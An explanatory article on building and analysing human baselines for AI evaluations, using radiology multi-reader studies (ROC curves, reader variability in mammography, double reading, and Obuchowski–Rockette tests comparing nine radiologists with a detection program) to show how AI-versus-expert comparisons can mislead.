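# Human baselines for AI evaluations: lessons from multi-reader studies

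## Readers, cases and ROC curves

A human baseline is the score that a specified group of people gets on a test that an AI system also takes. It makes the AI's score easier to interpret. An AI that answers 60% of a set of chemistry questions correctly might be far ahead of working chemists or far behind them, and nobody can tell which until some chemists take the same test. Claims that an AI "outperforms doctors" or has "reached expert level" depend on such baselines.

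*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for safety tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took the test as a human baseline, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, their working conditions and how their test differed from the AI's. It asks developers without a baseline to explain why and offer another point of comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three frontier developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. Across all the recommended details, including those on baselines, the developers reported many inconsistently and omitted a few entirely.

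Researchers have measured radiologists in this way for decades. Before approving a new imaging device, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires studies of how well people read the device's images. Dev Chakraborty, a medical physicist, describes the usual set-up in the online textbook chapter *An overview of the field*. Five or six radiologists interpret patients' images from both the new device and the existing one. The researcher knows which patients are ill, but the radiologists do not.

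The vocabulary of these studies applies to AI evaluations with little change. A *reader* is a person who judges cases or, by extension, any expert who answers benchmark questions. A *case* is one item to judge, such as a patient's images or a question. The *reference standard* is the answer used to score readers and AI, such as a biopsy result. A multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study has several readers judge several cases, and its analysis treats both readers and cases as sources of uncertainty.

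A typical claim is that the AI scored 84% and the doctors 71%. This leaves out how many doctors took part, whether another handful would have scored 80%, and who decided on the right answers. It also leaves out what the percentages are percentages of, which is easier to miss. That choice alone can produce a 13-point gap between an AI and doctors who are equally good at the task.

### One reader, 109 scans

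*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) gives one reader's ratings of the CT scans of 109 patients with neurological problems. The reader rated each scan from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). By the reference standard, 58 patients were normal and 51 were abnormal. The last two rows follow from the counts.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
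|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal patients | 33 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 2 | 58 |
| Abnormal patients | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 33 | 51 |
| False-positive rate if this rating or higher means "yes" | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.03 | |
| True-positive rate if this rating or higher means "yes" | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.65 | |

A threshold converts ratings into yes-or-no answers. With a threshold of 4, ratings of 4 and 5 count as "abnormal", and the reader correctly flags 44 of the 51 abnormal patients. This gives a *sensitivity*, or true-positive rate, of 86%. The reader correctly clears 45 of the 58 normal patients, a *specificity* of 78%, and wrongly flags the rest, a false-positive rate of 22%. Raising the threshold to 5 lowers sensitivity to 65% and raises specificity to 97%.

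Percent correct does not show these differences between thresholds. By coincidence, the reader gets 89 of the 109 patients (82%) right at either threshold, but misses 7 abnormal patients at the laxer one and 18 at the stricter one. The 82% also depends on the mix of patients, about half of whom are ill. If only 1% were ill, and the reader's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the reader would get 96% right at the stricter threshold and 78% at the laxer one. Metz (2006) points out in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* that someone who blindly called every patient in such a population healthy would get 99% right.

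Readers set different thresholds. Metz describes two radiologists who are equally skilled at reading mammograms, one of whom recommends a biopsy at the slightest hint of abnormality. That radiologist finds more cancers but also sends more healthy women for biopsies. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) write in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* that thresholds vary from person to person, with how common the disease is, and with what the reader thinks the benefits and drawbacks are. A fair comparison has to separate the choice of threshold from the ability to tell ill patients from healthy ones.

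### The curve and the area under it

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve does that by showing every threshold at once. It plots the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate on the vertical axis. The table gives the points (0.03, 0.65), (0.22, 0.86), (0.33, 0.90) and (0.43, 0.94). The curve joins them, starting at (0, 0), where the reader flags nobody, and ending at (1, 1), where the reader flags everybody. A reader who guesses moves along the diagonal between those corners. The better the reader, the closer the curve comes to the top left. An AI that gives each case a numerical score gets its curve the same way, by varying the threshold on that score.

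The area under the curve (AUC) condenses the ROC curve into one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. If one abnormal and one normal patient are drawn at random, the AUC is the chance that the abnormal one has the higher rating, with a tie counting as half. This can be checked by hand for Hanley and McNeil's reader, whose cases form 58 × 51 = 2,958 such pairs.

- The 33 normal patients with a rating of 1 each lose to the 48 abnormal patients with a higher rating, which makes 1,584 correctly ordered pairs.
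- The 6 normal patients rated 2 lose to 46 abnormal patients each (276 pairs), the 6 rated 3 lose to 44 (264 pairs), and the 11 rated 4 lose to 33 (363 pairs).
- That makes 2,487 pairs in the right order. Another 310 are ties, and in the remaining 161 the normal patient has the higher rating.

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{2487 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 310}{2958} = \frac{2642}{2958} = 0.893$$

This equals the area under the straight-line plot. The sum depends only on the order of the ratings, so relabelling the scale from 1–5 to 10–50 would not change it. Chakraborty stresses in *Ratings Paradigm*, another chapter of the textbook, that ratings are ordered labels and that one reader's 4 is not equivalent to another's. It therefore makes sense to compute an AUC for each reader, but not to average the ratings of several readers.

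A smooth curve through the same data has a larger area, 0.911, because five categories produce many ties and the straight lines between the few points miss some of the area under the curve. An AI with a finely graded score loses almost no area this way, so comparing it with the straight-line area of a person who used a five-point scale can favor the AI by 0.01 or 0.02.

The AUC can also mislead. Metz warns that when two curves cross, the one with the smaller total area may be higher in the range of false-positive rates that clinicians care about. An AI could therefore have the higher AUC because of its performance at thresholds nobody would use.

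### What yes-or-no answers leave out

In many comparisons of doctors with AI, the doctors say only "disease" or "no disease", as they do at work, rather than giving ratings. Each doctor's results therefore give a single point on the ROC plot, while the AI has a whole curve.

A single point determines an ROC curve only under strong assumptions. Chakraborty's chapter gives another reader's ratings of 60 healthy and 50 diseased cases and fits a smooth curve to them, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.87. If that reader had answered only yes or no, the simplest textbook model would have estimated an AUC of 0.82 from the single point at the most lenient threshold, or 0.92 from the one at the strictest.

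Faced with a scatter of single points, researchers tend to average them: mean sensitivity, mean specificity, and a mark on the plot for "the average doctor". It looks harmless. But suppose that two readers have exactly the same ability, and describe it with the *binormal* model, in which the reader's suspicion follows one bell curve for healthy patients and a second bell curve for ill ones. Let the two bells have the same width and lie 1.5 standard deviations apart. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the ROC curve is then

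$$\text{TPR} = \Phi\big(1.5 + \Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})\big)$$

and its area is 0.86. One reader is strict and the other lenient. The AI has the same curve as both.

| | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reader | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Lenient reader | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Average of the two points | 0.225 | 0.67 |
| AI of equal ability, at the same false-positive rate | 0.225 | 0.77 |

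The AI seems to find 10 percentage points more of the disease with no more false alarms, although the AI and the two readers are all equally good at the task. The "average doctor" performs like a person with an AUC of about 0.80, but no such person took part. Percent correct also makes the AI look better. With equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, the AI scores 77% and the two readers average 72%.

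This happens because an ROC curve of this kind bends downwards, so the average of any two points on it lies on the straight line between them, below the curve. For readers who share a curve, the error always favours the AI, but if readers also differ in skill, unusual combinations can push it the other way. The error is larger when the readers' thresholds are further apart. If the two readers instead had false-positive rates of 0.15 and 0.30, which have the same average, the AI's spurious lead would shrink to 1.5 points.

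The preprint *Docs are ROCs* (2020) made this complaint about medical AI in particular. In a blog post of the same name, the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner cites a systematic review in which more than 70% of the studies comparing people with AI reported such averages.

### Three ways to compare fairly

The cleanest fix is to collect ratings and compare AUCs. In the example, all three areas are 0.86 and the AI's lead disappears. Oakden-Rayner objects that outside mammography and a few similar tasks, doctors don't grade their confidence; they decide whether the patient needs a biopsy. He cites studies in which doctors who had to give confidence scores mostly used the two ends of the scale. He also cites a review of 51 imaging studies that all used such scores, 31 of them for tasks where clinicians never do. Chakraborty offers a workable compromise, which is to ask readers first whether the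 case is diseased and then whether their confidence is low, medium or high. Together the answers form a six-level scale, and the first answer also gives one unambiguous yes-or-no point on the ROC curve.

If the readers gave only yes-or-no answers, researchers can match the AI to each reader separately. They adjust the AI's threshold until its false-positive rate equals that reader's, compare the two sensitivities, and average the differences over readers. In this example, the AI and the reader have equal sensitivity in both comparisons, 0.44 in one and 0.89 in the other. The matching has to be done for each reader, because setting the AI to the readers' *average* specificity and then comparing average sensitivities repeats the faulty comparison from the table. Studies do use thresholds of this type. For example, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) published a plot of a mammography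 AI that marks where it matches the average sensitivity and the average specificity of 552 readers. How much this matters depends on how much the readers' own thresholds vary.

One can instead average along the curve by converting each rate to its position on the normal distribution, averaging those positions, and converting back. The strict and the lenient reader then average to (0.17, 0.71), which lies on their shared curve. The summary ROC curve that Oakden-Rayner recommends uses a similar idea with a slightly different transformation (logits). Statisticians developed it to combine several studies of one diagnostic test, and he treats each reader as a small study. When he applied it to the dermatologists in a skin cancer comparison by Esteva and colleagues, only four of them fell clearly below the fitted curve's confidence band, and the published "average" was near the band's lower edge.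 He concedes that the method still underestimates people somewhat in some simulations. It also understates the uncertainty that comes from cases, since all the readers usually see the same ones.

Even when each reader has a full ROC curve, averaging the curves takes some care, because averaging the parameters of the fitted binormal curves generally produces a curve whose area differs from the readers' mean AUC. Chen and colleagues give methods that keep the two equal.

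### Which readers, which cases

Even a fair figure is an estimate from one study, and Metz suggests asking what would happen if someone ran the study again. The result would change with different readers, because their skill would differ, and with different cases, because they would be easier or harder. Even with the same readers and cases it would move a little, because a radiologist who rates a scan 3 today may well rate it 4 next month. To measure this inconsistency, the same readers have to read the same cases a second time.

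A margin of error reflects only the sources of variation included in its calculation. Hanley and McNeil estimated a standard error of 0.032 for their reader's AUC of 0.893, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.83 to 0.96. This interval shows how much the AUC might vary with other samples of patients, but not with other radiologists, since only one took part.

Statisticians express the choice by calling readers and cases *random* or *fixed*. Random readers stand for a larger population, and the analysis allows for the luck of having drawn these ones. Fixed readers stand only for themselves. The same goes for cases. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, spell out what each combination permits:

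- With readers and cases both random, the conclusion extends to similar readers and similar patients.
- With readers fixed and cases random, it extends to new patients, but only as read by the people in the study.
- With readers random and cases fixed, it extends to similar readers, but only on the cases in the study.

To claim that "the AI beats radiologists", researchers need an analysis that treats the readers as a random sample of radiologists. An analysis that treats the readers as fixed supports only the claim that "the AI beats these five radiologists". Researchers often do the second kind without realizing it, by pooling everyone's answers. Pooling treats five readers with 100 cases each as one reader with 500 answers, so the calculation ignores the differences between the five. Hillis and Schartz advise using at least four readers, preferably more, for any claim about readers in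 general, and treating the readers as fixed when there are fewer. They complain that authors all too often fail to say which population their conclusion is about.

Allowing for readers and cases together is hard because a difficult scan lowers every reader's score, so the readers' results are correlated. Chakraborty, in *DBM method background*, credits Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz with the first truly successful method, in 1992. They recomputed each reader's AUC with one case left out at a time and analyzed the results with analysis of variance, a standard technique for splitting variation into its sources. In 1995 Obuchowski and Rockette instead modelled the readers' AUCs directly and let the errors correlate. Hillis, in *A comparison of the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz and Obuchowski-Rockette methods*, later showed that the two methods give identical results when their settings agree. Hillis and colleagues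 then unified and improved them, and most later work has been based on the Obuchowski–Rockette version, which is more general. Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, an FDA presentation, teaches as a basic principle that the analysis of a reader study has to account for variability in both readers and cases.

These authors repeatedly use one data set, in which five radiologists each rated MRI scans of the same 114 patients under two imaging techniques, giving 1,140 ratings. Of the patients, 45 had a tear in the wall of the aorta. Treating both readers and cases as random, Hillis and Schartz find a difference of 0.044 in straight-line AUC, with a p-value (the chance of a gap at least that large if the techniques were equally good) of 0.052. Smith and Hillis (2025), in *MRMCaov for R User Guide*, analyse the same ratings and get p-values of 0.13 with smooth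 binormal curves and 0.02 when they compare sensitivity with the threshold at 3. At the customary cut-off of 0.05, whether the difference is statistically significant depends on the *figure of merit*, the number chosen to sum up performance. Metz's rule is to choose it before calculating anything.

Hillis and Schartz also used these data to plan a follow-up study with an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05. The study would need 170 cases with six readers or 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough. These numbers are specific to this comparison of MRI techniques, but in general, adding cases does not reduce the uncertainty due to the choice of readers.

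## How much experts differ: 108 radiologists and the same 79 mammograms

How well a few readers represent a whole profession depends on how much its members differ. Beam, Layde and Sullivan (1996), in *Variability in the interpretation of screening mammograms by US radiologists*, measured this variation in mammography screening, which uses X-rays to look for breast cancer. They randomly selected 50 US centers accredited by the American College of Radiology. At these centers, 108 radiologists read the same 79 mammograms without knowing which women had cancer. The researchers knew who did from biopsies or two years of follow-up.

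Statisticians call this design *fully crossed*, because every reader judges every case. Nobody can score better than a colleague by getting easier patients.

The random draw of centers matters as much as the number of readers, because it lets the results apply to a defined population, radiologists at accredited US centers. UChicago Medicine's *Ability to read mammograms varies widely* describes a study in which researchers from four universities gave 100 mammography cases to 100 radiologists at continuing education meetings. That study had nearly as many readers, but radiologists who go to such meetings may be keener or less confident than average, and the data can't show which. Few AI baselines seem to start from a random sample of a profession. The mammograms in Beam's study were drawn less broadly than the readers, since they all came from one large screening center.

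Beam and colleagues calculated with 95% confidence that the highest and lowest radiologists differed by at least 40 percentage points in sensitivity and by at least 45 points in how often they recommended biopsies for women without cancer. Areas under the ROC curve varied less, by as much as 11%.

The AUC gap is smaller partly because it leaves out differences in threshold. AUC is also a compressed scale, so a gap of 0.11 is large. In the binormal model with normal distributions of equal width, at a false-positive rate of 10%, a reader with an AUC of 0.84 finds 55% of cancers and a reader with an AUC of 0.95 finds 85%.

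### How much of the spread is chance

Some spread would appear even if all 108 radiologists were equally good. Suppose that 45 of the 79 women had cancer (the number in the test set from the education meetings), and that every radiologist has an 80% chance of spotting each cancer. The standard error of one radiologist's sensitivity is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{45}} \approx 0.06$$

or 6 percentage points. The highest and lowest of 108 draws from a bell curve typically lie about five standard deviations apart, so these identical radiologists would spread over some 30 points.

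That figure is an upper limit, because some cancers are harder to see than others. If every radiologist found 27 of the 45 cancers and had a 50% chance of finding each of the other 18, average sensitivity would still be 80%, but the standard error would fall to 4.7 points and the range to about 24 points. If every radiologist found the same 36 cancers and missed the same 9, there would be no spread.

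A range of 40 points is therefore too wide to be chance alone, though chance may account for a good part of it. With 108 readers, it implies a standard deviation of about 7.9 points. Variances add, so removing the largest plausible amount of noise leaves

$$\sqrt{7.9^2 - 6.0^2} \approx 5.1$$

points of real variation, or a range of about 26 points in true sensitivity. This is a rough calculation, and it depends on the guess of 45 cancers. It also counts a lenient threshold as a real difference, which it is, but not a difference in skill.

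The same check can be applied to a smaller study, *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (Molins, Macià and colleagues, 2008), in which 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. Sensitivity ranged from 63% to 97%, a spread of 34 points. With so few cancers, chance could produce a spread of up to about 29 points among 28 equally good readers. Specificity ranged from 34% to 85%, a spread of 51 points, but with 170 healthy women chance could produce only about 15. The study is therefore clear evidence that the radiologists differed in how often they flagged mammograms that showed no cancer, but much weaker evidence that some were better than others at detecting cancer.

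In *Reader Variability in Mammography and Its Implications for Expected Utility*, Wagner, Beam and Beiden (2004) provide better evidence on skill. They ran an MRMC analysis of ROC curves on what they call a uniquely large set of mammography readings. The radiologists varied greatly in skill, and the samples were large enough to leave little uncertainty about the wider populations of readers and cases.

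Chance also affects claims that an AI "beat 82% of readers". If false positives are ignored and the AI has the same true sensitivity as the identical radiologists, 80%, it finds 36 of the 45 cancers on average and ranks in the middle. But it has an 18% chance of finding 39 or more, and with 39 it outscores about 82% of the radiologists, even though they are all as good at the task. The ranking can also understate an AI's ability. An AI with a true sensitivity of 84% is better than all of these radiologists, but if it finds 38 cancers, about the number expected, 18% of them will still outscore it.

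Whether an AI beats the best reader is an even worse measure, because the best score tends to rise with the number of readers. Under the same assumptions, the scores of five identical radiologists would typically span 14 points, and the scores of 108 would span 30. An AI could therefore beat the best reader more easily in the smaller study, even though the radiologists are equally good in both.

### Records from practice

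Radiologists read far more mammograms in everyday work than in a test, but few of them are from women with cancer. Barlow, Chi and colleagues, in *Accuracy of screening mammography interpretation by characteristics of radiologists* (2004), linked 469,512 screening mammograms read by 124 US radiologists to records of later cancers. Each radiologist read about 3,800 mammograms on average, but only 2,402 women were diagnosed with cancer within a year, or about 19 per radiologist. If a radiologist's true sensitivity is 80%, an estimate based on 19 cancers has a standard error of 9 percentage points, which is larger than in the test with 45 cancers. The standard error for a false-positive rate of 10% is only half a point.

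So practice records can show which radiologists recall too many healthy women, but they are a poor way to identify those who miss cancers. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005) illustrates this with the legal minimum workload in the US, 960 mammograms over two years. A radiologist who reads only that many screening mammograms will see two to four women with cancer a year. At a later National Academies workshop, one participant suggested using test sets to measure sensitivity and routine audits to measure specificity. Another recommended combining several years of data and looking at confidence intervals. A drawback of test sets is that people may read differently in a test than in the clinic.

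In practice, radiologists also see different patients. Dense breast tissue makes cancers harder to find, and a longer gap since a woman's last mammogram gives a tumor more time to grow. In a 2002 study of 24 community radiologists, Elmore and colleagues adjusted for differences in patients, radiologists and testing, and the range of false-positive rates more than halved. Some of the apparent difference between radiologists came from differences between the women they saw. A fully crossed test avoids this problem because every radiologist reads the same mammograms. An AI benchmark avoids it too if people and models answer the same questions, but not if each expert gets a different batch.

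Radiologists still differ widely in practice. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council cite Smith-Bindman and colleagues' study of 209 radiologists and more than a million women. False-positive rates ranged from 1% to 29%. Their standard deviation was 5 percentage points, far more than chance could produce at the average workload. Sensitivity ranged from 29% to 97%, but those extremes are hard to trust because there were few cancers.

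### What experience explains

Years of experience and number of cases read are not reliable measures of expertise, so an AI developer can't recruit people with 15 years in the field and assume the result is an expert baseline.

Barlow and colleagues found that radiologists who read more than 2,000 mammograms a year had 1.89 times the odds of detecting a cancer, compared with those who read 1,000 or fewer. If the low-volume group found 75% of cancers, the high-volume group would find 85%. But the high-volume group also had lower specificity. Radiologists with more years of experience had lower sensitivity and higher specificity. After the researchers adjusted for differences in the threshold for calling a mammogram positive, neither volume nor years had a detectable association with accuracy, and the AUC was 0.92 in all three volume groups. Experience seemed to change radiologists' thresholds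 without improving their ability to distinguish mammograms with cancer from those without.

Smith-Bindman and colleagues, however, used similar and partly overlapping data and concluded that radiologists who read 2,500 to 4,000 mammograms a year, with a focus on screening, had fewer false positives. The committee behind the 2005 report discussed both analyses with the researchers and a neutral biostatistician. It judged both methods defensible and found that neither study showed a significant effect of volume on overall accuracy. A later test by Beam and colleagues, with 110 randomly selected radiologists and 148 mammograms, also found no effect of volume or of years spent reading mammograms. Radiologists did somewhat worse if they had finished their residency longer ago or, oddly, if they had formal mammography training during residency.

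Specialization looks like a more promising guide to skill than years of experience. A 2021 press release on Newswise describes an analysis of 11 years of records from the National Mammography Database. Breast subspecialists, and radiologists who also did diagnostic mammography (the examination of women with symptoms or a suspicious earlier result), were more likely to reach acceptable performance across a range of measures. So were radiologists in the West and Midwest, while those who performed breast ultrasound were less likely to. These are associations, and acceptable performance may partly reflect a well-placed threshold. Still, they are a reason to ask what kind of work the people in a baseline do, as well as how long they have done it, though measuring their skill directly would be better than either.

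### One reader or two

Many screening programs have two radiologists read each mammogram. In *independent double reading*, neither knows the other's opinion, and the program acts on whichever opinion is more suspicious. The pair therefore catches every cancer that either radiologist catches, but also raises every false alarm that either raises.

In *Effect of human variability on independent double reading in screening mammography*, Beam, Sullivan and Layde (1996) formed 131 pairs from a national random sample of radiologists and calculated what each radiologist would gain from a partner. The pairs also read 79 mammograms, according to *Double-reading mammograms may not be better*, a news item on the study. With a partner, the average radiologist could expect the true-positive rate to rise by 8–14% and the false-positive rate by 4–10%.

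If two radiologists each found 80% of cancers and their misses were unrelated, together they would find 96%. The actual gains were smaller, presumably because a cancer that one radiologist misses is often hard for the other to see too.

A radiologist working alone could get part of this gain by relaxing the threshold for calling a mammogram positive. Suppose the radiologist starts with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and a second reader raises sensitivity by 11 points and the false-positive rate by 7. These figures are the middle of each range, if the percentages are read as points. The pair then finds 91% of cancers with a false-positive rate of 17%. In the equal-width binormal model, the radiologist alone could find 88% at that same false-positive rate. On these assumptions, only about 3 of the 11 points come from the second reader.

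The effect of double reading varied widely between pairs of radiologists, which the averages don't show. Some radiologists gained many true positives with few extra false alarms, while others gained few true positives with many extra false alarms. Adding a more experienced partner did not necessarily help a less experienced radiologist find more cancers. Beam and colleagues concluded that the decision to use double reading has to be made separately for each pair.

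Teams do better when they discuss their disagreements or pass them to another reader, which is called *adjudication* or arbitration. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council cite a review of ten studies in which double reading found 3 to 11 more cancers per 10,000 women. Acting on the more suspicious opinion meant recalling 38 to 149 more women per 10,000, but recalls could fall when readers used consensus or arbitration.

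*Screening mammography*, a study of double reading, reports on 54,808 women screened in the Capital Region of Denmark in 2012–2013, of whom 578 had cancer.

| | Cancers found | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 379 | 65.6% | 97.1% |
| Second reader | 356 | 61.6% | 97.6% |
| Consensus | 416 | 72.0% | 97.6% |

The consensus found 60 more cancers than the second reader at the same specificity, so a laxer threshold can't explain the gain. An AI with a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 97.6% would do better than the first and second readers but worse than their consensus, so it could accurately be described as either "better than a radiologist" or "worse than radiologists".

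The same ambiguity arises when researchers give benchmark questions to several experts and report the majority vote or the best score instead of the average. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to justify summarizing human performance with anything other than the mean or the measure they use for the model. The right baseline depends on the claim. Researchers need to compare an AI-human pair with a human pair to judge whether the AI could replace one of two readers, and compare the AI with the team's final decision to judge whether it could replace the whole process. According to the 2005 report, 88% of screening programs in the United Kingdom used some form of double reading, so the performance of radiologists working alone would be too low a baseline for most of them. In the United States, only 11% of surveyed facilities had two people read every screening mammogram,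 so a single radiologist was usually the right comparison there.

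## Nine radiologists against a detection program: testing the difference

After choosing a baseline, researchers have to test whether the gap between the AI and the readers would hold up with other readers and cases. The standard MRMC methods are designed for comparing two imaging techniques that every reader uses. A *standalone* AI, scored by itself and not as an aid to a reader, doesn't fit this layout because it is a single extra reader with one set of answers.

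Hupse and colleagues faced this problem in 2013 when they compared nine certified screening radiologists with a computer-aided detection (CAD) program that searched mammograms for malignant masses. Both read the same 200 cases, 80 with cancer and 120 without, and the radiologists worked without the program's help. Chakraborty later reanalyzed a similar data set from the same group in *Standalone CAD*, a chapter of his online textbook. The scores below come from his reanalysis and differ slightly from the published ones.

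### Finding the cancer in the right place

An ordinary ROC curve credits a radiologist for recalling a woman with cancer even if the reason was a harmless shadow elsewhere in the breast. Hupse and colleagues used a *localization ROC* (LROC) curve instead. Readers rated each case from 0 to 100 and marked its most suspicious spot. A rating above the threshold counted as a true positive only if the woman had cancer and the mark was close enough to the tumor. Any rating above the threshold for a woman without cancer was a false positive.

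One figure of merit was the share of cancers that a reader flagged and correctly located at a false-positive rate of 0.2. Fixing the false-positive rate allows a fair comparison between strict and lenient radiologists. All nine radiologists scored higher than the program's 0.592, with scores from 0.650 to 0.806 and an average of 0.710.

All nine radiologists beat the program, but they all read the same 80 cancers, so their wins are not independent evidence. If those cancers happened to be easy for people and hard for the program, all nine radiologists would have benefited at once.

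### The Obuchowski–Rockette model

Obuchowski and Rockette's model allows for this kind of shared luck. In *Introduction to the Obuchowski-Rockette method*, Chakraborty writes it as follows for a group of readers who all use one imaging technique:

$$\theta_j = \mu + R_j + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the score of reader $j$, and $\mu$ is the average score over the population of readers and cases. The reader effect $R_j$ is how far this reader's ability differs from the average, and it has variance $\sigma_R^2$ across readers. The error $\varepsilon_j$ reflects the particular cases in the study and the reader's inconsistency.

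Two numbers describe the errors:

- **Var** is the variance of one reader's error. If the same radiologist read many different sets of 200 cases, the scores would vary by this much.
- **Cov2** is the covariance between two readers' errors. It measures how far their scores rise and fall together, because a set of easy cases helps both.

The name Cov2 comes from the full model for several imaging techniques, which also has a Cov1 (one reader using two techniques) and a Cov3 (two readers using different techniques).

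To bring in the program, Chakraborty subtracts its score $\theta_0$ from each radiologist's score on the same cases:

$$\psi_j = \theta_j - \theta_0 = \Delta + R_j + \varepsilon_j$$

The mean effect $\Delta$ is the radiologists' average advantage over the program. This equation has the same form as the first, so researchers can use Hillis's test, which compares the average of a group of readers with a fixed number. Here that number is zero, which means no advantage.

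Var and Cov2 now describe errors in the differences. The errors for any two radiologists are correlated because they read the same cases and because both differences contain the same program score. If the program scored low on these cases by chance, all nine differences are too large.

The variance of the average difference over $J$ readers follows from the model. Each reader contributes an independent reader effect and an error, and each pair of readers shares Cov2:

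$$\frac{\sigma_R^2 + \text{Var} + (J-1)\,\text{Cov2}}{J} = \text{Cov2} + \frac{\sigma_R^2 + \text{Var} - \text{Cov2}}{J}$$

The last numerator is easy to estimate, because it is the expected value of the ordinary sample variance of the $J$ differences. Statisticians call this sample variance the reader mean square, $MS_R$. The standard error is therefore

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\text{Cov2} + \frac{MS_R}{J}}$$

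Averaging over more readers shrinks only the second term.

### Estimating Cov2 from one set of cases

The nine scores give $MS_R$ directly, but they can't give Cov2. To measure that directly, the same radiologists would have to read many separate sets of 200 cases. Researchers have only one set, so they usually imitate the others with the *jackknife*:

1. Leave out the first case and recalculate all nine differences from the other 199.
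2. Put it back, leave out the second case, and continue until every case has had its turn. Each radiologist now has 200 slightly different values of $\psi_j$.
3. Calculate the covariance between the values of two radiologists, and average this over all 36 pairs of radiologists.
4. Multiply by $(K-1)^2/K$, where $K$ is the number of cases. For 200 cases this is about 198.

The same procedure gives Var, with each radiologist's variance in place of the covariances.

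The multiplication is needed because the recalculated values barely vary, since any two of the reduced sets share 198 of their 199 cases. When the figure of merit is the percentage of correct answers, leaving out case $k$ lowers the average by $(x_k - \bar{x})/(K-1)$. The variance of the recalculated averages is then $s^2/(K-1)^2$, where $s^2$ is the variance of the individual answers. Multiplying by the factor gives $s^2/K$, the standard formula for the variance of an average.

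Other methods give similar answers. For the AUC of one radiologist in the MRI study of the aorta, Chakraborty gets a variance of 0.000699 with the jackknife and 0.000690 with DeLong's method, a formula specific to AUCs. The bootstrap, which draws random samples of cases with replacement, gives 0.000686 with 20,000 samples but only 0.000585 with 200. The jackknife has the advantage of working for any study design and figure of merit, as Smith and Hillis note, so it can handle the location score.

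### One difference, two p-values

The radiologists' average advantage is 0.1185, and $MS_R$ is 0.00281. Hupse and colleagues used an ordinary t-test, which treats the cases as fixed and so leaves out Cov2. On Chakraborty's data this gives

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.00281}{9}} = 0.0177, \qquad t = \frac{0.1185}{0.0177} = 6.7, \qquad p = 0.00015$$

This is overwhelming evidence that radiologists like these would beat the program on these 200 cases. To draw a conclusion about other mammograms, Chakraborty treats the cases as random too. The jackknife estimate of Cov2 is 0.00307, which gives

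$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{0.00307 + \frac{0.00281}{9}} = 0.0581, \qquad t = \frac{0.1185}{0.0581} = 2.04, \qquad p = 0.042$$

The difference is the same, but the standard error has more than tripled. The 95% confidence interval for the radiologists' advantage now runs from 0.004 to 0.233, so the advantage might be negligible or very large. Cov2 accounts for 91% of the variance, so recruiting more radiologists would have helped little.

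The p-value also depends on the *degrees of freedom*, which measure how well the data pin down the standard error. With few degrees of freedom, a t-test requires a larger gap. The t-test with fixed cases has $J - 1 = 8$. For random cases, Chakraborty gives Hillis's formula in *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis*:

$$\text{df} = (J-1)\left(\frac{MS_R + J\,\text{Cov2}}{MS_R}\right)^2 = 8 \times \left(\frac{0.00281 + 9 \times 0.00307}{0.00281}\right)^2 \approx 937$$

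The number is large because the uncertainty from having only nine radiologists affects just a small part of the standard error. The formula treats Cov2 as known exactly, a generous assumption for an estimate from 80 cancers and 120 healthy women.

Obuchowski and Rockette's original test for two techniques used far fewer degrees of freedom, just $J - 1$, and was much too cautious. Chakraborty tried it on 2,000 simulated studies in which the techniques were equally good. A valid test with a cut-off of 0.05 should have found a false difference in about 100 of them, but this one found none. He told Hillis, who suggested the new formula, which raised the false alarm rate to the correct 5%. With the original test's 8 degrees of freedom, the p-value here would have been 0.076 instead of 0.042.

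A claim about only these nine radiologists that also covers new cases treats readers as fixed and cases as random. The variance of the average is then $(\text{Var} + 8\,\text{Cov2})/9$. Var is 0.00534, so the standard error is 0.0576 and the p-value is 0.040, almost the same as when both are random. In this study, the result depends much more on whether the conclusion extends to other cases than on whether it extends to other radiologists.

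This is partly because the radiologists probably differed less in ability than in their scores. Chakraborty's tables list 0.00281 as $\sigma_R^2$, but that figure is $MS_R$, the variance of the observed scores, which includes luck. Subtracting the part due to luck gives $0.00281 - 0.00534 + 0.00307 \approx 0.0005$. The standard deviation of true ability is then about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 5.3 points for the observed scores. This estimate is rough because it comes from only nine people.

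### Where the claim disappears

Chakraborty ran both analyses with four figures of merit. In the row for a false-positive rate of 1, every rating counts as positive, so the result depends only on the location of the mark, which the AUC does not take into account.

| Figure of merit | Program | Radiologists' average | p, cases fixed | p, cases random | 95% interval for the difference, cases random |
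|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers located at a false-positive rate of 0.05 | 0.450 | 0.493 | 0.22 | 0.67 | −0.16 to 0.24 |
| Cancers located at a false-positive rate of 0.2 | 0.592 | 0.710 | 0.00015 | 0.042 | 0.004 to 0.23 |
| Cancers located at a false-positive rate of 1 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.00043 | 0.041 | 0.005 to 0.21 |
| AUC | 0.817 | 0.849 | 0.012 | 0.32 | −0.031 to 0.094 |

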